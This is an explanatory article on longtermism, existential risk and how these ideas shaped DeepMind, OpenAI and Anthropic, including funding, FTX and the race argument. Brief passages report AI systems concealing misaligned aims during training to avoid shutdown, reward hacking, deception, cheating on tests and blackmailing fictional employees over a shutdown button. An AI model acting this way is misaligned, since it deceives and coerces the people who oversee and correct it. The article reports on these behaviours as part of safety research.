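# Longtermism and existential risk in AI industry discourse

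## What longtermism and existential risk mean

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Academic philosophers, many of them at Oxford, developed both ideas from about 2002 onwards, and people who build, fund and comment on AI have drawn on them ever since. Some take these ideas as a reason to build advanced AI quickly, or to build it first so that it is safe, while others take them as a reason to slow down or stop. Critics reply that this discourse hides harms AI already causes, helps sell AI products, or lets large companies shape regulation.

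People often run the two ideas together, and each comes in more than one version.

### Existential risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect and how severely. A risk can be personal, local or global in scope, and endurable or terminal in severity. "Terminal" covers both death and irreversible damage that leaves the victims with little chance of the life they want. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

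The word "permanently" excludes many disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom counted among these "endurable" risks a world war fought with conventional weapons and even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, though he did not think such events minor.

A danger also counts as a "risk" in this sense if the bad outcome has some probability given what is known at the time. Bostrom counted the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because some people then feared it might ignite the atmosphere, though physicists now know it could not have. This standard is easy to meet, and most of the serious disagreement about AI is over how large the probability is.

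A decade later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) divided existential catastrophes into four classes, only one of which is extinction. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In "flawed realization", humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismal form that cannot be fixed. In "subsequent ruination", humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but then permanently loses them.

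Some odd-looking results follow. A stable world regime that blocked new technology for good would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died of it, which is one reason why longtermists argue over whether delay is itself a danger. And by "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its biology. If our descendants altered themselves until they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, he thinks the change might be very desirable, and that closing off any such change for ever might be the catastrophe. (Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics, count this transhumanist strand among the roots of the pursuit of advanced AI.)

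In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks more simply, as risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without mentioning technological maturity. Ord names three ways to lose that potential: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers, and a dystopia from which nobody escapes. In ordinary speech, "existential" tends to suggest only extinction, for which the exact term is "extinction risk".

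### Longtermism

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. Until then, people who held the view had described themselves with phrases like "interested in x-risk reduction". He first defined it as the view that effects on the very long-run future are the most important determinant of the value of what we do. He later renamed that view "strong longtermism" and kept "longtermism" for a milder thesis, partly because he expected most people to find the milder one attractive. The milder sense has stuck. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define longtermism as roughly the view that positive influence on the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

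MacAskill argued for longtermism from three premises on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. His premises were that future people matter morally, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that we can make a difference to the world they live in.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) offer a test case for the first premise in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. Someone must choose between sparing one person torture in ten years and sparing two people the same torture in a hundred years, all else being equal. The three philosophers think it is clearly right to spare the two. They accept that economists discount future money, since people expect to be richer later and an extra pound will then matter less to them, but they see no such reason to discount pain. Their reasoning extends an older argument of effective altruists, above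 all Peter Singer, who held, according to Prospect magazine, that distance in space is no excuse for tolerating suffering. The premise concerns how much people matter, and it still allows for special ties, such as a parent putting her own child first.

The second premise depends on how many people can be expected to live in the future. If humanity has one chance in a thousand of lasting another billion years, about as long as the Earth stays habitable, and ten billion people live in each century, the expected number of future people (the number in each possible future, weighted by its probability) is at least 100 trillion, more than 10,000 times the number alive today. Settling space or creating conscious software would raise it enormously. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) list scenarios ranging from 10¹⁴ future lives, with people confined to Earth, to 10⁴⁵,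 with digital minds spread across the Milky Way. They use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, but concede that the largest future to which one assigns any probability tends to account for most of the total in such calculations.

Evidence bears more on the third premise than on the others. Nobody can trace the effects of most actions, and perhaps of any action, after a few decades. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis, and they respond with the idea of a persistent state, a condition in which the world stays for a very long time once it has entered it. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls around until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one persistent state, and they argue that a world controlled by AI systems that copy themselves indefinitely is another. If people can now change the odds of the world entering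 one persistent state rather than another, the effect does not wash out.

Someone can accept all three premises and still rank the far future as one priority among several, but strong longtermism goes further. Greaves and MacAskill's main version makes two claims about the most important decisions people face today. Every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future here means everything after some distant point, for example a hundred years from now. This thesis is about value, but Greaves and colleagues also defend a companion thesis about duty. They support it with Singer's case of a child drowning in a shallow pond, which is meant to show that a person must take an action when it has much better effects than the alternatives and requires little more sacrifice.

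Ord's writing is close to the stronger view. He calls protecting humanity's future "the defining challenge of our time". MacAskill has been more guarded, telling 80,000 Hours that he was very confident of the weak form but "less happy to stand up in public and defend" the strong one.

### Why a small change in risk can outweigh a large present benefit

Bostrom borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit between three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second would prevent all later human history.

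Numbers turn this thought into a rule for spending. Take the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, 10¹⁴ future lives, and a project that cuts the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸:

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶

The project is worth as much as saving a million lives. The paper's benchmark for doing good now is bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, so saving a million lives that way would cost about $4 billion. On this view, anyone who could fund the same small reduction in risk for less than that would do more good by funding it than by buying bednets.

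The calculation assumes that creating a good life has value comparable to saving one. Many people reject this. On "person-affecting" views, it matters that lives go well, but not that there are more good lives, so extinction is far less bad than the multiplication implies. Greaves and colleagues answer that people with these views should still be strong longtermists, because they can affect how well future lives go, for instance by influencing the values of powerful AI. Greaves and MacAskill say their case may also depend on an assumption they consider controversial, about how to treat very small probabilities of very large payoffs.

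The 10⁻⁸ comes from several examples in which Greaves and MacAskill estimate the expected number of lives saved per $100.

| Use of $100 | If 10¹⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Health systems that can stop pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Preventing an AI catastrophe | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

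The same $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives in the near term. On the cautious count in the left-hand column, only spending on AI risk saves more lives than that, while spending on asteroids and pandemics saves fewer. If we set aside space settlement and digital minds, then, AI is the only one of these examples that supports a strong longtermist conclusion. The AI figures are also the least well supported in the table. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming century, and assume that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of that risk. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates.

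### Why people think AI poses such a risk

Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included "badly programmed superintelligence." In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The argument has since become more detailed. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives a compact version, which runs roughly as follows.

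1. Developers will build AI systems that match and then exceed people across a wide range of work, including planning and strategy.
2. The aims of those systems may differ from the ones their developers intended. Developers train a system with a reward function, a rule that scores its outputs, and scores capture intentions badly. One program paused Tetris for ever so as not to lose. Another, trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level, turned out to have learned to go right: when researchers moved the coin, it kept going right.
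3. For a wide variety of aims, a system does better if nobody switches it off or alters it. A capable system with the wrong aim would therefore have reason to perform well in training and conceal that aim.
4. If such systems together became powerful enough to defeat any human response, people would lose control of what happens next, and would not get it back.

Shulman and Thornley add that rivalry makes this worse. Companies and states racing each other may cut corners, and the developer who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to deploy.

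Greaves and MacAskill describe a second route, in which the AI does exactly what its owner wants. An authoritarian government that got superintelligence first could use it to dominate the world, suppress every rebellion and keep its ideology in place indefinitely. Humanity could survive this, but by Bostrom's and Ord's definitions it would still be an existential catastrophe if the result were bad enough and permanent.

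Published estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI vary. In 2020, Ord put it at 10% over the next century. In a 2022 survey, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability to extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley, who report both figures, call their AI estimates the most speculative in their chapter. They also note that answers to an earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in question wording.

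### The communities involved

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Ord helped start it after founding Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge a share of their income to effective charities. His early concern was global poverty, and he says he was slow to shift his focus to the future. Many others in the movement made the same shift, and the movement became a main source of money and staff for work on AI risk, though many effective altruists still prioritize poverty or animal welfare.

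The rationalist community grew up online in the late 2000s around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong. Its members try to reason better, paying close attention to probability and to the biases psychologists have found in human judgment. Yudkowsky was also among the first people to warn about superintelligent AI, and the community has been concerned with the subject from the start. The community shares many members with effective altruism, but it has no programme of giving, and a rationalist need not be a longtermist.

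The AI safety research community is concerned mainly with control of advanced AI and with catastrophic outcomes. Its members work in universities, non-profit institutes and the companies that build the most capable systems. The AI ethics community is concerned mainly with bias, accountability and the social effects of AI already in use. Its members ask, for example, whether a hiring tool treats some applicants unfairly, and who is responsible when it does. The labels don't describe the division well, since safety researchers often make moral arguments and ethics researchers worry about unsafe products. Some people belong to both communities, and the rest disagree mostly about which harms deserve attention first.

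### Holding one idea without the other

Longtermism greatly strengthens the case for preventing human extinction, but people can fear extinction without caring about the distant future. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), Scott Alexander, a blogger well known among rationalists, asked fellow effective altruists why they should begin with the moral standing of people in the year 30,000 when AI that escapes human control might kill them and everyone they know. Counting only people now alive, he valued a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world at about 7,000 lives, which would cost some $30 million to save through the best charities. If 10¹⁴ future lives are included, the same chance is worth 100 million lives.

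Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument about governments. They put the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The figure relies heavily on Ord's estimates and is no more reliable than they are. If it is even roughly right, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention. They think a democracy should not use the longtermist argument, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by the living for minuscule reductions in risk.

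A person can also be a longtermist without worrying about AI, since none of the three premises is about AI. A longtermist who expects advanced AI to be easy to control, or very far off, might work on pandemics or climate change instead. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks faster economic and technological progress is one of the best ways to improve the long run.

Alexander doubted that the difference between the two outlooks often matters in practice, since both recommend preventing catastrophes in the coming decades. MacAskill replied that he thought this agreement was fragile. People who care only about the present generation might learn how much well-behaved AI could do for them, decide that the risk is small compared with the benefit, and want AI sooner. They might also overlook the danger that people learn to control AI and then use it to lock in bad values, which MacAskill believes could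 account for a large share of the value the future could lose.

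## How the ideas entered AI companies

Many of the people who first worried about superintelligent machines had originally wanted to build them. Some of them met in the 1990s on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. Extropians were transhumanists who hoped that technology would end ageing, copy minds into computers and carry people into space. The economist Robin Hanson posted there, as did Bostrom, then a student, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager.

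In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It first aimed to create superintelligence as soon as possible, because Yudkowsky then thought a superintelligent mind would work out for itself what was right. He gave up that view within a few years, and the institute turned to how to make such a machine safe before anyone switched one on. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. Neither institute had much money. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a survey of the field by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the annual budget of each at about $1 million.

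### DeepMind

From 2006 the Singularity Institute ran a conference called the Singularity Summit, with money from the investor Peter Thiel. Two of DeepMind's three founders spoke there in 2010: Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, and Shane Legg, who had won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian branch after his doctorate. They and the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, wanted to build "artificial general intelligence", a machine that could do anything a brain can do. Few investors were interested in AI of any kind.

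LittleSis, a database of links among powerful people, records that Hassabis met Thiel at the conference. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, reports that Yudkowsky introduced them and that Hassabis, once among the world's best junior chess players, had spent a year planning to win Thiel over with chess. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time) in DeepMind and became its first major investors.

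Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, came to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays. He gave money to MIRI and co-founded two organisations that study existential risk, one at Cambridge in England and the other, the Future of Life Institute, in Massachusetts. People often name him and Thiel as DeepMind's original backers. Tallinn corrected this in a comment on a forum post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. He wrote that he took no part in the first funding round, and that his fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company.

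Around 2012, over lunch at SpaceX, Elon Musk told DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis that he meant to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk had not considered that, and he soon bought a stake in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

The founders' concern also shaped the sale of the company. When Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind, Hassabis and his partners demanded that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any general intelligence it built. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the terms. Google accepted them and paid $650 million. The ethics board first met at SpaceX in August 2015. By then, Musk no longer owned any of DeepMind.

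### OpenAI

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and unexpectedly became a best-seller. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) summarized its thesis as a warning that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and in October called AI probably the biggest existential threat. He then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute to researchers, enough to fund both MIRI and Bostrom's institute for five years.

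Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, read the book too. Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone, which is the same distinction between disaster and extinction that Parfit had made with his two wars. On 25 May he wrote to Musk, in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. A few days later he told a conference that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies", as Galef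 (2015) reported in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*.

Musk gave a different account when he testified in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He traced the organisation to an insult from Larry Page, then Google's chief executive (Fortune, 2026). At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, Page had described a future in which people merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence compete. Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. The quarrel may well explain why Musk committed to OpenAI, but Altman's email came about two months before the party. Musk and Altman dined with several researchers a few weeks after the party, and they announced OpenAI in December.

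Altman has also credited Yudkowsky, whom he called "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. Yudkowsky became one of the company's fiercest critics, and others in his circle objected at once. OpenAI had promised to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible, and Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on Scott Alexander's blog, responded with a parable about a cheap nuclear device that explodes if its builder makes any mistake. Leaders who fear that one country will monopolise the device send the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. The parable illustrates how openness increases the danger if the main risk is an accident rather than a monopoly.

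Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had similar doubts, and cited the parable when it explained why it was funding OpenAI anyway. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) sets out the terms: $30 million over three years from March 2017, no shares, and a board seat for Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, who would help oversee safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger grant. It wanted influence over an organisation that might matter enormously if powerful AI arrived within 20 years. It described itself as willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large impact, which is the same expected-value reasoning that Greaves and MacAskill use.

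The older institutes got far less. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records a grant of $1,995,425 in the same month. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years that October. MIRI had been the first institute to warn of the risk, but it received one-eighth as much as the frontier company. Open Philanthropy had earlier granted it $500,000 "despite strong reservations" about its research.

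The effect of the $30 million grant on OpenAI is hard to establish. OpenAI had already moved away from openness before the grant, saying it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons. Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021, and during his term OpenAI created a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. The grant page discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

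### Anthropic

According to OpenAI's timeline, Musk left in February 2018 after failing to get majority ownership and full control, and the for-profit arm followed in March 2019. Amodei, who led the work on the language model GPT-3, thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial. Five people told Metz and colleagues that Amodei and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman and left when this failed. The New York Times account puts the group that founded Anthropic in 2021 at about 15, while AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counts at least eleven.

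Effective altruists and people close to them supplied much of the early money. Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million on 28 May 2021. Tallinn led it, and the other investors included Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation now called Polaris Ventures. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested, though he was not part of this group.

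In April 2022 Anthropic announced a much larger second round of $580 million, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, as did Tallinn and the foundation. The Block, citing a later court filing, reported that Bankman-Fried invested $500 million in October 2021, for a stake that stood at 7.84% by early 2024. His $500 million was about 86% of the round. In 2023 Amazon and Google together committed $6 billion, more than eight times what the first two rounds had raised.

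Tallinn had doubts about what he had paid for. He said in 2023 that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that another company was also "proliferation", and that he was not sure anyone should be doing this work. (His shares have since made him a multibillionaire.)

### How the vocabulary spread

In the 2000s Yudkowsky wrote of "Friendly AI". From about 2014 researchers increasingly said "alignment", meaning the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. In June 2015 Altman used the phrase "AI safety", while Galef, writing for the Future of Life Institute, described Altman's worry as one about "value alignment". In 2017 Open Philanthropy expected Karnofsky to press OpenAI for more "alignment research".

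Inside the companies, "alignment" came to cover ordinary product work. A 2022 Anthropic announcement mentions a dataset for training models "more aligned with human preferences". By May 2023 Anthropic was using "AI alignment techniques" for methods that help a system follow precise instructions and cope with hostile users. This use is technically connected to concerns about existential risk, since researchers worried about superintelligence helped develop training on human judgments, which also makes chatbots more useful. But readers of a product announcement can't tell from the word "alignment" alone whether the writer is worried about extinction.

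Online forums were the oldest channel. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009, and the Effective Altruism Forum and the AI Alignment Forum came later. Company researchers, independent writers and donors debate there under the same posts. Tallinn, for example, corrected a stranger's claim about Tallinn's investments. Some texts served as introductions, such as Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*, which explains Bostrom's argument to newcomers and cites Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, whom the ideas had already reached, as people who share the concern.

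The ideas also entered AI companies through people who followed the effective altruism movement's career advice. Effective altruists first became known for "earning to give": in 2013 MacAskill argued that someone might do more good by taking a lucrative job and donating the money than by working for a charity. The movement's careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, later ranked risks from AI among the most pressing problems and advertised jobs at the leading AI companies. Newcomers could then get some training through fellowships such as MATS, which pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors. Open Philanthropy spent $709,567 on extending MATS and granted a university laboratory at Berkeley about $2.6 million for computing power. It had publicly explained the purpose of such spending, saying it hoped that its partnership with OpenAI would make safety work more respectable and give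 leading thinkers better careers in it.

"P(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, began as slang on forums whose users like to put numbers on their beliefs. After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, journalists began asking executives for their estimates. They often didn't specify whether "doom" meant extinction or any existential catastrophe, or by what date, so two people who gave the same number may have disagreed about the risk.

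### Longtermism as an ideology of Silicon Valley

In *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, Kessler (2024) argues that longtermism has become an important ideological source for the leaders of large technology companies. Kessler models this argument on a 1996 essay by Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, who described a "Californian Ideology" that fused the counterculture with free-market economics. Kessler relies largely on statements and donations as evidence. Musk called MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* a close match for his philosophy. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, wants humanity to spread into space and grow to a trillion people. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan wrote in 2015 that many more people will live in future generations than are alive today, and that society should invest for them now.

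Kessler focuses on how longtermism treats time. People who believed in progress saw the present as one stage in an improvement that would continue anyway, and they looked to the past for proof. Longtermists see the present as a moment of extreme danger on which everything later depends, and they give the past little weight. On this view, those who work on the decisive technologies appear to have exceptional moral importance, and people living in poverty far from the centres of power appear to have little. Kessler considers this self-serving, and calls longtermism an ideology in the critical sense of a belief that covers up injustice.

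The charge of self-flattery has some merit. According to the New York Times, DeepMind's founders believed that their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Kessler's evidence for the influence of longtermism itself is weaker. MacAskill proposed the word in 2017, when DeepMind was seven years old and OpenAI nearly two. Musk and Altman were motivated in 2014 and 2015 by the fear that machines would kill everyone, which does not require any view about the distant future. Zuckerberg and Chan's sentence is general enough to apply to climate change or pensions. Kessler also wrongly says that Musk's $10 million donation went to the Future of Humanity Institute; GiveWell names the Future of Life Institute as the recipient.

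The funding is better evidence of longtermist influence. By Kessler's count, Open Philanthropy has given $480 million to causes it labels longtermist. In 2022 Bankman-Fried and his colleagues started the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who had handled Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI, ran the fund, and MacAskill advised on its grants.

### FTX, the OpenAI board and the effective altruist label

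After hearing MacAskill speak, Bankman-Fried had gone into finance to earn money and give it away. FTX collapsed in November 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he had misappropriated billions of dollars of customers' money since 2019, and a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Forkast reported that prosecutors alleged the $500 million invested in Anthropic was also customers' money. The stake was one of the bankrupt exchange's best assets. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* describes court documents in which the estate arranged to sell most of the stake for $884 million.

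The scandal damaged effective altruism's ideas as well as its finances, because Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, had talked about risk as other effective altruists did and had stolen on an enormous scale. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the judge at his sentencing described him as "betting on expected value", weighing the risk of getting caught against the chance of large gains. MacAskill had responded in November 2022 that anyone who deceived customers in this way had abandoned the movement's principles. Expected-value reasoning does not by itself justify fraud, and most effective altruists accept moral limits on what one may do for a good end.

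On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Two of the four directors behind the decision had links to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of one of the movement's main charities. After investors and staff revolted, the board reinstated Altman within five days, and Toner and McCauley left.

Kessler cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's directors thought Altman was doing too little about longtermist concerns. Metz and colleagues write that the directors no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. The board's announcement gave a narrower reason for removing Altman, that he had not been consistently candid with it. Emmett Shear, whom the board made interim chief executive, wrote that the cause was not any specific disagreement about safety, and Toner later said that the directors had learned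 of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. These statements suggest that the dispute was more about honesty than the far future, though directors who expect AI to be very dangerous have more reason to mind if the company's chief executive misleads them.

By then few industry leaders wanted the effective altruist label. Altman had called the movement "incredibly flawed", according to a Wall Street Journal report that month. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated, although she was married to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic that year. Anthropic had associated itself with the movement in public less than its funding might suggest. Its announcements of 2021 and 2022 mention neither effective altruism nor longtermism, and describe the aim as systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust". Thiel went furthest, saying in a lecture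 reported by Gizmodo that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science. He gave Yudkowsky, whose conference he had once paid for, as an example.

The vocabulary of existential risk remained in use at AI companies after FTX failed. In May 2023, six months after the failure, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That July, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to what it called superintelligence alignment. Many of the people stayed too. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who had spent formative years among London's rationalists, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. Afterwards, in September 2026, Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* remarked on how prominent the three overlapping communities still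 were in AI.

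## The case for building advanced AI first in order to make it safe

OpenAI and Anthropic both say publicly that the technology they are building could go catastrophically wrong. They say they are building it anyway because other people will if they don't, probably with less care. Altman expressed this idea in his 2015 email to Musk. The companies have since developed it into a fuller case, often called the race argument, which has four premises.

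1. Powerful AI is coming, whether or not any one developer takes part.
2. How safe it turns out to be depends partly on who leads.
3. Research on making it safe requires the most capable models.
4. A developer with such models has more influence over laws and industry norms than an outsider has.

The argument's conclusion is therefore that a developer who takes the danger seriously should build at the frontier. Proponents concede that building is dangerous and claim only that the world is in less danger with cautious people among the leaders than with all of them standing aside. Showing that the danger is grave is not enough to defeat this argument, because who leads matters more when the danger is greater.

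### How the companies state it

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and committed itself to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It said it had to be at the cutting edge to do this, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

In the Charter, OpenAI also made an unusual promise to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. The promise would typically apply if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. This implies that OpenAI cared more about whether the leading developer was careful than about being the leader itself,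 though it left OpenAI to judge which rivals were careful enough.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest defence of the claim that safety research needs frontier models, and it offers four reasons. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Anthropic's own Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Researchers also need to learn how well such methods work as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic adds in a footnote that renting access to another company's model is not enough, since some of the research involves retraining a model or studying its inner workings.

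Later experiments support this in part. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one in which researchers altered a model's internal state so that it treated a test as a real situation, and its behaviour got worse. This required access to the model's internals. In another experiment, Anthropic's model Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button. But Anthropic found that other companies' leading models often did the same, so outsiders can evidently do some important safety research on models they did not build.

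The companies have become more emphatic that powerful AI is coming anyway. In 2023 Anthropic argued mostly from trends. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and models improved predictably with it. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei wrote that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" because market forces drive it, but that people can still change how large the risks are. By 2026 he thought powerful AI was so simple to make that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He wrote, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." The trends Anthropic cited in 2023 are good evidence that companies will keep building if nobody stops them, but not that stopping them is impossible.

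The evidence on influence is mixed. According to Amodei, Anthropic supported and helped craft California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large AI developers to disclose their safety practices. Other companies have adopted parts of Constitutional AI. But he also reports that policymakers in Washington have largely rejected chip export controls and modest AI regulation, the measures Anthropic pushed for hardest. It is also hard to know whether the state laws would have passed without a frontier company's support.

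### *The Adolescence of Technology*

Amodei published this essay of about 20,000 words on 26 January 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote it to jar others and provoke a public debate. He asks readers to imagine that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears around 2027, with 50 million minds that are each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He then identifies five risks that a national security adviser would fear from such a country.

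| Risk | What Amodei fears | Main remedies he offers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | AI systems act against people on their own account | Training a model's character, studying its inner workings, monitoring it in use, transparency laws |
| Misuse for destruction | A disturbed person or terrorist gets expert help with a biological weapon | Filters on models, screening of orders for synthetic genes, better vaccines and air purification |
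| Misuse for seizing power | A government or company uses AI for surveillance, propaganda or conquest | No chips for China, AI for democracies' defence, firm limits on its use against their own citizens |
| Economic disruption | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs go within one to five years, and wealth concentrates | Better data, reassigning staff, philanthropy, progressive taxes |
| Indirect effects | Medicine changes too fast, people become dependent on AI or lose their sense of purpose | Using trustworthy AI to foresee and prevent the problems |

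In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn (2026), thought Amodei's essay worth reading more for these remedies than for its warnings. Most of the remedies are mild for such large dangers. Amodei wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", starting with disclosure and adding stricter rules only as evidence of danger accumulates. He also admits that there are limits to what companies will do voluntarily. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and a competitor could save that money by not using them. He believes "the only solution is legislation" for the risk that AI systems turn on people.

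Amodei positions himself between people who dismiss the danger and people who think it overwhelming. Some who dismiss it say that AI will do only what its developers train it to do. He responds by listing behaviours that no developer wanted, including deception, blackmail and cheating on tests.

Amodei is equally critical of what he calls "doomerism", the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. Pessimists usually argue that AI systems will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Amodei thinks they treat a vague conceptual argument as proof and assume a machine fixed on one narrow goal, whereas real models learn a wide range of humanlike personas from their training text. His own, less specific worry is that training is unpredictable and may produce odd behaviours that are both persistent and destructive. A model might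 conclude from reading about morality that humanity deserves extermination because people eat animals. He considers such failures a real risk, though not inevitable or likely from first principles, and thinks the odds of overcoming the dangers are good.

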